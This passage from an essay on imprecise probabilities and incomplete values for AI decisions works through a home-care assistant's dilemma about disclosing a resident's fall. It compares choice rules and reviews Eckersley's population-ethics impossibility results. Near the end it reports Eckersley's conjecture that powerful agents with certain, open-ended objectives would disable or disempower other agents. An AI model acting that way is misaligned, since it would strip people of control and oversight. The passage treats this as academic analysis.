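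Some people would keep the set but attach a probability to each member. If the system then acts on the weighted sum, it is using a single distribution again. Levi's deeper objection is that a probability judgment is neither true nor false, even though it can be true or false that someone holds it, so there is no fact for the second layer of probabilities to be about.

### Overruling unanimous judgments

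The *weak Pareto principle* requires that if everyone ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too. Averaging can violate this principle when people differ about both facts and values. Suppose Ann is 90 percent sure that a phone call would bring the daughter to visit, and she scores a visit at 1 and a call without a visit at −5. Ben is 90 percent sure that the daughter would stay away, and he scores the two outcomes the other way around. Each gives the call an expected value of 0.4, against 0 for not calling. If the assistant averages their probabilities and scores separately, it gets a 50 percent chance of a visit and a value of −2 whether or not she visits, so it doesn't call.

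According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, no single probability-utility pair, other than those they already hold, is in general guaranteed to respect their unanimous preferences. A set containing both Ann's pair and Ben's pair does respect them. It is less clear whether it should, since Ann and Ben share a preference only because they disagree about both the probabilities and the utilities.

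Szabo and Modgil found a different violation. Their method lets the credence in a moral theory vary with the action under evaluation, because a theory may judge one action reliably and another poorly. In one version of their firefighting case, the robot considers two theories:

| Theory | Initial credence | Save the insulin | Save the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism, which calculates the consequences of each act | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
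| Two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them | 0.4 | 4 | 3 |

Both theories rank saving the insulin higher. Szabo and Modgil again apply a reliability factor of 0.1, this time to the credence behind every calculated score. They do not reduce the credence behind the score of 3, because that score comes from a simple rule about saving lives. After rescaling, the credences for the insulin are still 0.6 and 0.4, but those for the patient are about 0.13 and 0.87. The insulin scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 and the patient scores 0.87 × 3 = 2.61, so the robot saves the patient.

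Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with any method that is sufficiently responsive to the theories' scores and lets context change the credences freely. They regard it as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. They give the example of the University of California, Berkeley, where they say women had higher admission rates than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that admitted few people. They conclude that the violation is not a defect.

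The Berkeley comparison may support the opposite conclusion. The department figures are the better guide to whether departments treated women unfairly, and the combined figure is misleading. By analogy, the robot should trust the ranking on which both theories agree. A set of valuations would guarantee this ranking as long as each valuation used the same credences for both actions, since saving the insulin would then score exactly 1 point higher whatever the credences were. The robot's doubt about its forecast seems better represented in the scores. If saving the insulin might turn out to be worth very little, its scores should be ranges, and the theories may then no longer agree.

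### Whether moral credences are probabilities

All of this assumes that someone's confidence in moral theories should obey the rules of probability. In *Bayesian Variations*, Vallinder (2018) examines whether the three standard arguments for applying those rules to ordinary beliefs extend to moral ones.

Dutch book arguments show that a person whose credences break the rules of probability will accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Accuracy arguments show that some other credences would be closer to the truth than theirs however things turn out. Representation theorems show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if they maximise expected value with ordinary probabilities.

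Vallinder concludes that the arguments largely carry over, assuming that moral claims can be true or false. But he finds the representation theorems less convincing here, because they imply that different moral theories' scores are always comparable. He also allows that sets of probabilities may describe moral belief better than single probabilities do.

Someone who thinks that moral claims are neither true nor false can still use a set of valuations. The numbers from 0.4 to 0.7 are then weights on values, and the theorem about incomplete preferences still applies. The resident or the agency can narrow the set by ruling out some weights, but evidence can no longer make a weight more probable.

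If w is a credence in the welfare theory, evidence can change it. Suppose the assistant meets a consideration that is three times as likely to arise if the welfare theory is correct as if the autonomy theory is correct. Updating raises 0.4 to about 0.67 and 0.7 to about 0.88. T is now the best option on every valuation, so the evidence has settled the case, though updating doesn't always go this smoothly.

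### Evidence that widens the interval

The philosopher Roger White describes a puzzle about a claim X about which you know nothing. He writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side, then paints over the heads and tails markings so that you can't tell which side is which. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

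Before the toss, every member of your credal set gives heads a probability of 1/2. If "X" lands facing up, the coin landed heads if and only if X is true, so a member that gave X probability x now gives heads probability x. Since you knew nothing about X, x could be anything from 0 to 1, and your probability of heads spreads from 1/2 to [0, 1]. If "not X" lands facing up instead, each member moves to 1 − x, which also gives [0, 1]. This spreading is called *dilation*.

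White objects that you know in advance that your interval for heads will be [0, 1] whatever you see, so if you trust your future self, it should apparently be [0, 1] already. One reply is that each probability function in the set obeys this principle. If it gives X probability x, its probability for heads will be x after one outcome and 1 − x after the other, and these average 1/2, its current value. The objection depends on treating the interval as the whole belief, but the two outcomes lead to different sets with the same interval. In one set, every function gives heads the same probability as X, and in the other, the same probability as "not X".

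The reply doesn't remove the practical problem. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of exactly 1/2 to the claim that it ought to tell the daughter, and then asks an adviser whose reliability is completely unknown. If the adviser is right with probability r, the answer "tell" moves the assistant's probability to r, and the answer "don't tell" moves it to 1 − r. Since r could be anywhere from 0 to 1, either answer widens the assistant's probability from 1/2 to the interval [0, 1].

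The statistician I. J. Good showed that with a single probability distribution, free information never makes a decision worse on average. Dilation weakens that result, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an attempt to rescue part of it. The assistant's problem also shrinks quickly if it knows a little about the adviser's reliability. For example, if the adviser is right between 60 and 90 percent of the time, "tell" gives [0.6, 0.9] and "don't tell" gives [0.1, 0.4].

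### Credences that never move

Suppose the assistant starts with no view at all about whether the welfare theory or the autonomy theory is correct, and so gives the welfare theory a credence of [0, 1]. Let H be the claim that the welfare theory is correct, and let a and b be the probabilities of some evidence E if H is true and if it is false. Each member then updates by the formula

p(H given E) = a × p(H) / (b + (a − b) × p(H))

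Members that started at 0 or 1 stay there. The formula is continuous, so the other members still cover every value in between. As long as a and b are both above zero, the interval stays at [0, 1] however much evidence arrives, which philosophers call *belief inertia*.

The statistician Peter Walley accepted the result. He argued that complete ignorance is a trivial state from which one should not expect to learn much, but that evidence can narrow a set that is nearly as wide. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, a credence of [0.01, 0.99] becomes roughly [0.08, 0.999] after one piece of evidence. After three independent pieces of the same strength, its lower end is about 0.88.

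Trimming the ends does not always work, however. Vallinder considers a coin of unknown bias and the set of all priors that rule out no range of biases and give heads an initial probability strictly inside some interval, such as 0.2 to 0.8. He proves that after any number of tosses, for every value in the interval, some prior in the set, once updated, still gives heads that probability on the next toss. This happens because the tosses barely change some of the priors. A prior equivalent to having already seen 790,000 heads in a million tosses starts at 0.79, and after 500 heads in 1,000 new tosses it still gives heads a probability of about 0.7897.

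Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of imagined heads to imagined tails, but that seems insufficient because it restricts members' starting estimates but doesn't limit how confident they are. Limiting the total number of imagined tosses works: if each member starts with at most 10, every member's estimate ends up between about 0.495 and 0.505.

Any such limit goes beyond the evidence. Vallinder thinks this is a serious problem for people who adopt sets to avoid believing more than the evidence supports. A designer who adopts sets for practical reasons can accept this, provided the limit is explicit.

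### Exact end points

If nobody can justify a weight of exactly 0.55, a range of exactly 0.4 to 0.7 seems just as hard to justify. A designer could use a set of ranges instead, but that set would need exact boundaries too. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that one should avoid this regress by using a single probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the pragmatic answer that a model should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. A model of the tides, for example, has to include the Moon but can leave out Venus. The home-care case largely supports this answer. The same five pairs are settled and the same five are open wherever the lower end of the interval falls between 0.28 and 0.54 and the upper end between 0.64 and 1. A single weight gives much less stable results, since moving it from 0.58 to 0.59 reverses the choice between K and T.

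The end points of the range matter when one of them is near a weight at which two options change order. If the range were 0.4 to 0.58, K would beat T on every valuation, but if it were 0.4 to 0.59, their order would be open. A designer can check for this by listing these weights for each pair.

Training a system to report good interval end points is harder than training it to report good single probabilities. Single probabilities have *strictly proper* scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score only if it reports its actual probability. No rule that scores a set of probabilities with a single number has this property. An engineer therefore can't simply reward a system for honest intervals as they can for honest probabilities.

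### Scarce and conflicting evidence

A wide interval can result from conflicting evidence as well as from little evidence, though Walley tentatively proposed reading it as a sign of little evidence. Suppose one designer has asked nobody about welfare and autonomy and guesses that the weight lies between 0.4 and 0.7. Another has interviewed 1,000 people, half of whom firmly favour 0.4 and half 0.7. If both designers use convex sets, both record [0.4, 0.7]. More interviews would probably help the first designer, but the second already has plenty of evidence, and the interval is wide because that evidence conflicts.

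Narrow intervals can mislead too. In White's puzzle, the probability of heads starts at exactly 1/2 because of how he set up the coin, not because anyone has watched many tosses.

Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a richer model in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with their example of three tennis matches. In the first, the players are known to be evenly matched. In the second, nothing is known about either player. In the third, one player is known to be much better, but it is not known which. Gärdenfors and Sahlin assign a measure of reliability to each possible value of the probability that the player who serves first will win. Reliability peaks sharply at 0.5 for the even match, is spread out for the unknown players, and is high near 0 and 1 but low in the middle for the mismatch. A decision-maker then considers only the probabilities that are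 reliable enough for the situation.

For the designer who conducted the interviews, the reliability measure would peak at 0.4 and 0.7. For the designer who asked nobody, it would be low and flat. A high threshold would leave the interviewer with two separate clusters of weights, which is another reason not to require convexity. Gärdenfors and Sahlin say little about how to measure reliability, although their method needs only an ordering from less to more reliable. Even this richer model cannot represent a glut. Some systems do so with an interval whose lower bound exceeds its upper bound, which no set of valuations can produce.

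## Rules for choosing when the valuations disagree

The weights from 0.4 to 0.7 leave five pairs of the assistant's options unranked, but the daughter may ring tonight and ask how the day went. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) calls this predicament "decisional inescapability", meaning that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging. Theorists have proposed several rules for choosing from an unfinished ranking, and the rules give different results in the home-care case.

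### Seven rules applied to one fall

Let v(a) be the score of option a on valuation v, and let L(a) and H(a) be the lower and upper ends of the option's interval. If the facts are uncertain too, v(a) is an expected score.

| Rule | Option a passes if | Home-care case |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | H(a) ≥ L(b) for every option b | T, K, U, D |
| Maximality | no option b has v(b) > v(a) on every v | T, K, U |
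| E-admissibility | on at least one v, v(a) ≥ v(b) for every b | T, K |
| Γ-maximin | L(a) is the highest of all the options | U |
| Γ-maximax (the optimistic rule) | H(a) is the highest | K |
| Hurwicz, with α = ½ | αL(a) + (1 − α)H(a) is the highest | K |
| Minimax regret | the largest value of [best score on v − v(a)] is the smallest | U |

Interval dominance uses only the end points of each option's range of scores. It keeps any option whose highest score is at least 5.3, which is U's lowest score and the highest minimum of any option. Only E is removed. Maximality compares options pair by pair, so it also removes D, which scores below T at every weight. E-admissibility keeps only options that come first on at least one valuation. K comes first at lower weights and T at higher ones, so both remain, but U is removed because it never comes first.

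The other four rules give each option one number. The lowest scores are 5.3 for U, 4.8 for K and 4.4 for T, so Γ-maximin selects U. K has the highest single score, 6.6. Hurwicz's rule averages each option's lowest and highest scores, which gives 5.7 for K and 5.3 for both T and U.

An option's regret on a valuation is how far it scores below the best option on that valuation. T's regret peaks at 2.2 when w = 0.4, where K has the best score, 6.6. K's regret peaks at 1.4 when w = 0.7, and U's never exceeds 1.3. D and E do worse, with maximum regrets of 2.7 and 4.3.

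Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, proves how the rules nest. An option with the highest H comes first on the valuation where it reaches that score, so it is E-admissible. An option that comes first on some valuation cannot lose to any one rival on every valuation, so it is also maximal. Every maximal option passes interval dominance. Γ-maximin always selects a maximal option, because a rival that was better on every valuation would also have a higher lowest score, but the selected option need not be E-admissible, as U shows.

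Interval dominance is the most permissive of these rules and is known to wrongly keep options like D. Troffaes avoids some such cases by first removing any option that another matches or beats in every state. The equivalent step here would remove D, which is worse than T on both values. But if D's autonomy score were 2.1, D would survive that step even though T would still beat it at every weight from 0.4 to 0.7. The rule is mainly useful as a first filter, since it takes little computation and never discards an option that maximality or E-admissibility would keep. The philosopher Henry Kyburg discussed a stricter version, which permits an option only if its lowest score is at least as high as every rival's highest. Bradley notes in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* that this version often permits nothing, as is the case here.

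### Whether a compromise has to come first somewhere

Maximality permits U because U scores higher than each rival under at least one valuation. U beats T by 5.3 to 4.4 at w = 0.4, and it beats K by 5.3 to 4.8 at w = 0.7. E-admissibility rules U out because no single valuation ranks it at least as high as both T and K.

Sen defends maximality, as did the statistician Peter Walley. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) imagines a man named Ashraf who can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh, with no deaths, or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Ashraf may reason as carefully as possible and still find neither choice at least as good as the other. In Sen's terms, both choices are then *maximal*, because no available option is better, but neither is *optimal*, which would require being at least as good as every other option. Sen thinks a reasoned choice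 only needs to be maximal. He recalls Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't tell which of two haystacks was better, although either was better than starving.

This seems a good reason to let the assistant choose T or K, but what to do about U is still unsettled. Ashraf and the ass each have two serious options, and maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options.

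Isaac Levi's objection to maximality needs three options. *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi 1999) considers two bets on a hypothesis whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1, along with the option of not betting. The first bet wins $55 if the hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false. The second wins $55 if the hypothesis is false and loses $45 if it is true. Whatever the probability, at least one bet has an expected value of $5 or more, so declining is never best. If each bet instead wins $45 or loses $55, both have an expected value of −$5 at a probability of one half, and declining is best at that probability.

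E-admissibility forbids declining in the first version and allows it in the second. Maximality allows it in both, because neither bet beats declining at every probability. Levi concludes that maximality discards information about how much each option gains or loses. The same happens in the home-care case, where U would remain maximal with any fixed score above 4.8. Maximality allows a compromise scoring 4.9 as well as one scoring 5.6, although only the second ever ranks first.

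Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, gives a test for bad compromises. In the paper's example, George wants to stay in Iraq, Tony wants to leave at once, and a phased withdrawal is the second choice of both. Each man's worst option is scored 0 and his best 1. If the phased withdrawal scores below 0.5 for both, it is "second worst", and no weighted average of their views can rank it first. Among T, K and U, the assistant's compromise, U, scores about 0.41 on the scale for w = 0.4 and about 0.36 on the scale for w = 0.7. U is therefore second worst, and Levi would forbid it.

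Bradley objects to a different feature of E-admissibility. The rule permits U when the only alternative is T and when the only alternative is K, but forbids U when both are available. This violates *union consistency*, the principle that an option permissible on each of two menus should be permissible on the combined menu. Levi accepts the violation. In his view, someone who chooses U over T has only found U best on one permissible valuation, not judged it better than T, so the choice doesn't determine whether U is permissible on a larger menu.

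Bradley recommends maximality only as a necessary condition for a reasonable choice. The rule identifies options to reject but does not endorse every option that remains. This fits a moral conflict well, because the assistant has better grounds for rejecting D than for endorsing T, K or U.

The permissible choices also depend on which pairs of probabilities and utilities the set includes. When facts and values are both in doubt, Levi's rule, as *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* defines it, pairs every permissible probability distribution with every permissible utility function. Ann and Ben both favoured phoning the daughter, but for opposite reasons. Levi's rule would add Ann's probabilities with Ben's scores, and Ben's probabilities with Ann's scores. Not phoning is worth 0. Phoning is worth 0.4 on each original pair but −4.4 on each new one, so both choices become permissible.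 Levi defends the extra pairs on the grounds that probabilities should depend on evidence and not on what anyone values, which seems plausible here.

### Lotteries over moral wrongs

Suppose the assistant tosses a fair coin, tells the daughter if it lands heads, and keeps the confidence if it lands tails. The expected score is the average of 2 + 6w and 9 − 6w, which is 5.5 at every weight. The toss therefore scores 0.2 more than U on every valuation.

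Adding lotteries to the menu changes most of the results for U. U is no longer maximal. Γ-maximin switches from U to the fair coin, and minimax regret switches to a lottery with about a 39 percent chance of telling the daughter, whose largest regret is 0.86. Troffaes gives a similar example with money, in which a sure gain of 2.35 is maximal even though a lottery over two other gambles has an expected gain of 2.4 whatever happens.

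In general, if the set of valuations is closed and convex and the menu is finite, an option fails E-admissibility exactly when some lottery over the other options beats it on every valuation. Walley observed that the two rules therefore coincide when every lottery over the options is itself an option. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that the rules can still differ when the set of probabilities is not closed, but the range from 0.4 to 0.7 is closed because it includes its end points.

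Levi replies that menus containing every lottery over their options are the exception, and that if they were the rule, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. This reply is weaker for an AI assistant, which can always generate a random number, though it is harder to say whether the assistant may use one to decide whether to betray a confidence.

The best argument for the toss is that both sides prefer it to U. For someone who weights welfare at 0.4, the toss offers an even chance of 6.6 or 4.4, and for someone who weights it at 0.7, an even chance of 4.8 or 6.2. The toss also gives the two sides an equal chance, which people often consider fair when they cannot share something.

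However, nobody receives the 5.5. If the coin lands heads, the assistant breaks confidence, and at w = 0.4 the result scores 4.4, well below U. The resident might also accept a considered decision to call the daughter but resent a random one. Sen (1997) calls this "process significance", meaning that people may care how a choice comes about and who makes it. The assistant's scores don't account for it. If using a random procedure lowered the score by more than 0.2 points at every weight, no lottery between T and K would beat U across the whole range, and U would pass maximality again.

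Using an expected score raises a further problem if telling the daughter violates a right, because the score counts a 50 percent chance of a violation as half as bad as a certain one. Some moral theories reject that weighting, and on those theories deliberately risking a betrayal may be wrong in itself.

The case for E-admissibility is weaker if a designer excludes lotteries for these reasons, because the rule would still forbid U. Bradley finds it odd to reject an option because of a lottery that isn't available, and that seems right here. There is little reason to keep U if the designer accepts lotteries, since the toss is better by every standard in the set.

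### Rules that restore a complete ranking

Γ-maximin ranks all five options, with U first, followed by K, T, D and E. It treats two options with the same lowest score as equal, and improving one of them by 0.01 settles the choice between them. The assistant still stores the whole range of weights, but it chooses as though L were its utility function, so the conflict doesn't appear in its choices.

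In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler showed which preferences produce this rule. Their axioms include completeness and uncertainty aversion, which requires that mixing two equally good options never produces something worse than either. Another axiom, certainty-independence, requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a single option whose outcome is certain.

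The argument for the rule is that it guarantees a minimum score. U scores 5.3 whichever weight between 0.4 and 0.7 is correct, while T could score 4.4. The rule also fits a preference that experimenters have often observed. Given the urn of red, blue and yellow marbles, many people would rather bet on red, whose probability is known, than on blue, whose probability is unknown. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some experiments suggest that such preferences are less common than theorists usually assume.

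Troffaes describes Γ-maximin as the best strategy in a game against an opponent who picks the probabilities to hurt you. Nobody is picking the weight on welfare to hurt the resident, so Γ-maximin's worst-case guarantee may not be worth the benefits given up for it.

Bradley illustrates a drawback of Γ-maximin with a coin whose bias could be anything. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. The other pays a penny whatever happens, plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The first bet's lowest expected value is 0 and the second's is one penny, so Γ-maximin selects the second. If the coin is fair, the first is worth 50 pence and the second about 1.1 pence. Maximality and E-admissibility permit the second bet, because it is better if the coin always lands tails, but they don't require it.

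Γ-maximin can also reverse a choice between two options when the same possibility is added to both. Suppose there is an even chance that the care agency will order the assistant to tell the daughter, and the assistant has to plan what to do if no order comes. Without the possible order, the rule favours U, whose lowest expected score is 5.3, over K, whose lowest is 4.8. With it, the lowest expected score is 5.5 for "T if ordered, otherwise K" and 4.85 for "T if ordered, otherwise U", so the rule favours K. This reversal violates *independence*, one of the conditions in the theorem about incomplete preferences, and causes problems in sequences of choices.

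Under Γ-maximin, a rejected option can become the choice when new information rules out some valuations. If the family and the agency narrow the weights to between 0.56 and 0.6, the lowest scores become 5.4 for K, 5.36 for T and 5.3 for U, so K replaces U as the choice. Under interval dominance, maximality or E-admissibility, ruling out valuations can only remove options from the permitted set.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed his rule for people who find both the worst case and the best case too extreme. It averages the two, and the weight on the worst case, α, measures pessimism, so α = 1 gives Γ-maximin and α = 0 gives the optimistic rule. The optimistic rule always selects an E-admissible option, but here it selects K for its 6.6 at w = 0.4 and ignores its 4.8 at w = 0.7. Hurwicz's rule selects K when α is below about 0.72 and U when it is above. Someone would have to justify the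 choice of α, which is no easier than justifying a value of w. At α = ½, each option gets exactly its score at w = 0.55, because the scores are linear in w, so the assistant is again relying on the single number that the set of valuations was supposed to replace.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, protects against choosing something far worse than the best available option. It also ranks every option on a given menu, and in the home-care case it gives the same order as Γ-maximin. Bradley adapts it to sets of probabilities and finds that it avoids some of the other rules' mistakes. For example, it selects the bet on one head over the bet on ten because the first bet can do at most a penny worse than the second. The rule's weakness is that each option's regret depends on the other options on the menu.

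### Scales and menus

Γ-maximin requires the valuations to share a zero point. Suppose the designer adds 2 to every option's welfare score. Within each valuation, every option gains the same 2w points, so the ranking and the distances between options stay the same. But the lowest scores are now 6.2 for K, 6.1 for U and 5.2 for T, so Γ-maximin selects K. Interval dominance, the optimistic rule and Hurwicz's rule have the same weakness because they also compare scores across valuations.

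Minimax regret makes the same choice after the change because it measures differences within each valuation. But it requires the valuations to share a common unit. If all the scores at w = 0.7 shrink by a tenth, and those at lower weights by proportionally less, down to no change at w = 0.4, K's largest regret falls to 1.26. That is below U's 1.3, so the rule chooses K.

Maximality and E-admissibility don't require a common zero point or unit, because they use only each valuation's own ranking. This is a strong reason to prefer them when the valuations come from different moral theories. A lottery doesn't change this, because if the coin toss beats U on a valuation, it still does after rescaling.

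Removing options can cause a different kind of instability. Suppose the daughter's phone is off, so the assistant can no longer choose T or D. Under minimax regret it had planned on U, but K's largest regret is now only 0.5 and U's is still 1.3, so it switches to K even though it was not going to choose T or D. This violates *contraction consistency*, the principle that an option permissible on a larger menu stays permissible on a smaller one that includes it.

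Interval dominance and maximality satisfy both contraction and union consistency because they compare options in pairs. Γ-maximin, the optimistic rule and Hurwicz's rule also satisfy both, because they score each option independently of the others. E-admissibility satisfies contraction consistency but not union consistency, and minimax regret violates both.

Such violations may not always be mistakes. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that rational choice under this kind of uncertainty aims at robustness, which depends on context and can legitimately break the usual consistency conditions. U, for example, is attractive partly as a compromise between telling the daughter and keeping the secret, so it loses some of its appeal if telling her is impossible. In an AI system, however, these violations pose a practical danger, because anyone who can add or remove options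 may be able to steer the choice.

### When several options remain

If the assistant uses E-admissibility, it still has to decide between T and K. Levi holds that when a conflict is unresolved, a rational act need only be "admissible", not optimal, and he lets people apply a second criterion to the admissible options. One such criterion is to choose the option whose lowest score is highest, which favours K by 4.8 to 4.4. Levi sees this as applying a further value, such as security, once the valuations can't narrow the options any more, rather than as pessimism about which valuation is right. He doesn't require anyone to use it.

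The order of the two steps matters. Walley would apply the same second criterion to the maximal options, which include U, and the assistant would choose U. Under Levi's version, the assistant surprisingly switches from K to U when the daughter's phone is off. U is then E-admissible, because it beats K at weights above about 0.617, and it has the higher lowest score. Under minimax regret, the assistant switched in the opposite direction. Bradley counts this failure of contraction consistency as another objection to Levi's proposal, while Levi says it occurs because there is no complete ranking for the choices to reveal.

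A second criterion seems most defensible when it adds a consideration that the scores left out. Reversibility could do this in the home-care case, because the assistant can keep the secret tonight and tell the daughter tomorrow, but it cannot take back a call. Judges face a similar problem when they remain uncertain after considering law and justice. *Second-Order Decisions in Rights Conflicts* describes a proposal by the legal scholars Charles Barzun and Michael Gilbert that such judges settle the dispute by a second-order procedure, a method for deciding how to decide.

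The assistant could also pick at random. This suits the haystacks, but between T and K it amounts to the coin toss and is open to the same moral objections. In *Difficult Choices*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit treats picking as one of several kinds of case, alongside dilemmas and "big decisions". She lists other ways people cope with difficult choices, including escaping the choice and reducing it to an easier one.

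Looking for another option sometimes makes the choice easier. Suppose the assistant finds that a nurse could visit tonight without telling the daughter, and the designer scores this at 7 for both welfare and autonomy. The new option then scores 7 at every weight, which is higher than any other option scores at any weight in the range, so all seven rules select it. The assistant can use the set of valuations to work out how good a new option must be. To beat all the current options throughout the range, it has to score more than 6.6 at w = 0.4 and more than 6.2 at w = 0.7.

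Searching for information is different from searching for options. Sen distinguishes *tentative* incompleteness, which more facts or thought could remove, from *assertive* incompleteness, which is the conclusion of reasoning that has gone as far as it can. Even when the incompleteness is tentative, Sen considers "find out more" an evasive answer to someone who asks what to do now.

Finally, the assistant can defer to a person, which may be valuable in itself if it matters who makes the choice. But deferring takes time, and until someone answers, the assistant is keeping the confidence, because the daughter still does not know about the fall.

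## Arguments for giving an AI system incomplete values

Several researchers argue that a designer who dislikes all these rules would be mistaken to go back to a single score, even though it always gives an answer. Their arguments start from paradoxes in population ethics, how machines learn from people who have to choose, and what an optimising system can recognise.

### A cycle of four worlds

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, begins with population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems in this field, each showing that no complete ordering can satisfy a short list of plausible conditions. The simplest one that Eckersley presents has four conditions, which all assume that other things are equal:

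- **Quality.** Some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Inequality aversion.** Take any group at a high level of welfare, and any two lower levels. If enough people are at the lowest level, it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to be at the middle level.
- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, the first is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the second, then the first is better.
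- **Dominance addition.** Adding people whose lives have positive welfare, while making everyone else better off, doesn't make a population worse.

These conditions can conflict with only four worlds. Suppose that welfare levels from 1 to 3 count as very low, that W1 is a population the quality condition favours, and that a million people are enough for the inequality aversion condition to apply.

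| World | Who exists | What the conditions require |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 10 people at 100 | at least as good as W4 (quality) |
| W2 | the same 10 at 101, plus a million at 1 | at least as good as W1 (dominance addition) |
| W3 | 1,000,010 people at 2 | at least as good as W2 (inequality aversion) |
| W4 | 1,000,010 people at 3 | better than W3 (egalitarian dominance) |

Following the cycle back to its start makes W1 better than itself. No utility function can represent that, so a system with a utility function must violate at least one of the conditions.

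There is little doubt about the mathematics. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives much shorter proofs and corrects an apparent problem in the sixth theorem. The conditions are easier to question. Some philosophers reject the quality condition and accept the Repugnant Conclusion, but Arrhenius's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) still derives an impossibility after replacing the avoidance of that conclusion with a weaker and more convincing condition. Inequality aversion is also doubtful. In the example, it requires ten people to go from excellent lives to lives barely worth living so that a million others can gain one point each, and someone might think that no number of such small gains justifies that loss.

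Eckersley replies that people disagree so much about which condition to give up that it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a high-stakes system. Learning the answer from people doesn't help either, because a learned utility function would still violate a condition, and people who compare the worlds two at a time will give answers that form a cycle.

It is less clear how many systems the theorem affects. The home-care assistant never chooses how many people will exist, and its five options can be ranked without a cycle at any weight w. Eckersley's examples are systems that allocate doctors' time or control weapons, which do trade some people's lives against others'. He also expects similar theorems about freedom, knowledge and fairness, and notes that research on fairness has already produced some. Even so, a theorem about population size gives no reason to think that telling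 the daughter (T) and keeping the confidence (K) are incomparable.

### What a partial order gives up

Eckersley's remedy is to let some pairs of worlds be incomparable while keeping the ordering transitive, which makes it a *partial order*. If W1 and W4 are incomparable, the system does not rank W4 above W1, so it doesn't violate the quality condition outright. Eckersley calls this "uncertain satisfaction".

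At least two of the four conditions must hold only uncertainly. Suppose instead that only W1 and W4 are incomparable and the other three conditions hold in full. Then W4 is better than W3, W3 is at least as good as W2, and W2 is at least as good as W1. By transitivity, W4 is better than W1, which violates the quality condition. The same reasoning applies whichever pair is incomparable, because any three comparisons in the cycle determine the fourth.

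Replacing two of the links with incomparability can be enough. If W1 is incomparable with both W2 and W4, the other two links can stay as they were, but W1 then has to be incomparable with W3 too.

This escape works by weakening "at least as good" to "not worse". The two phrases mean the same thing in a complete ordering, but here W1 is neither worse than W4 nor at least as good. Some of the original intuition remains, because the Repugnant Conclusion, as Arrhenius states it in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, requires the huge population to be *better*, and the partial order doesn't rank it that way. Dominance addition isn't weakened, because its wording requires only "not worse".

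Eckersley's theorem doesn't determine which conditions to weaken, but weakening egalitarian dominance would be much harder to accept, because W3 would then not be worse than W4, even though everyone in W4 is better off. Arrhenius and Stefánsson argue that Hájek and Rabinowicz's account of incommensurability has this problem. In their view, the account can block one argument for the Repugnant Conclusion only by giving implausible weight to inequality, and it then implies that one population is not worse than another of the same size, even though everyone in the second is better off than anyone in the first.

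The weakening also affects how the system acts. Under maximality, a system choosing between W1 and W4 may choose W4, because it does not rank W1 above W4. It would then bring about the world that is better according to the Repugnant Conclusion, even though it does not rank that world above W1.

### Probabilities over orderings

When intuitions conflict, one of them may be false. People who discover that their beliefs are inconsistent usually look for the mistake rather than conclude that the facts are incomplete. Eckersley's other proposal, in which the system assigns probabilities to complete orderings, suits this view better. Each condition then has some probability of being violated.

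Eckersley proves that for a cycle with n links, these probabilities can't all be below 1/n. This is because every complete ordering breaks at least one link, so the probabilities of breaking the links add up to at least 1. With four worlds, at least one condition has at least a 25 percent chance of being violated. If the system is certain of egalitarian dominance, at least one of the other three conditions has at least a one-in-three chance of being violated.

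Suppose the system gives a probability of 25 percent to each of four orderings (best first):

- W1, W4, W3, W2
- W4, W3, W2, W1
- W3, W2, W1, W4
- W2, W1, W4, W3

Each ordering breaks one condition, so each condition has a 75 percent probability of holding. But if the system treats "probably better" as "better", the original cycle returns. Eckersley suggests a safer rule. The system chooses the option most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by some margin, and otherwise asks a person. Here each world has a 25 percent chance of being best, so the system would ask a person.

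Every ordering in this version is complete, so it is not really an argument for incomplete values. The cycle gives a designer a reason to avoid treating a single ordering as certain, but it doesn't show whether the values themselves are incomplete or only people's knowledge of them.

### Moral certainty and power

Eckersley ends with two conjectures about side effects. The *totalitarian convergence conjecture* is that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended, so that more is always better, will in almost all cases try to disable or disempower other agents because they might get in the way. The *pluralistic non-convergence conjecture* is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't do this unless the other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Eckersley reasons that agents who doubt their own values are more likely to tolerate other people's choices,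 and points out that totalitarian politics has often rested on moral certainty.

Eckersley did not prove either conjecture. Later work, such as the survey *On Controllability of AI* (2020), discusses the impossibility results, but no proof or refutation of the conjectures seems to have appeared.

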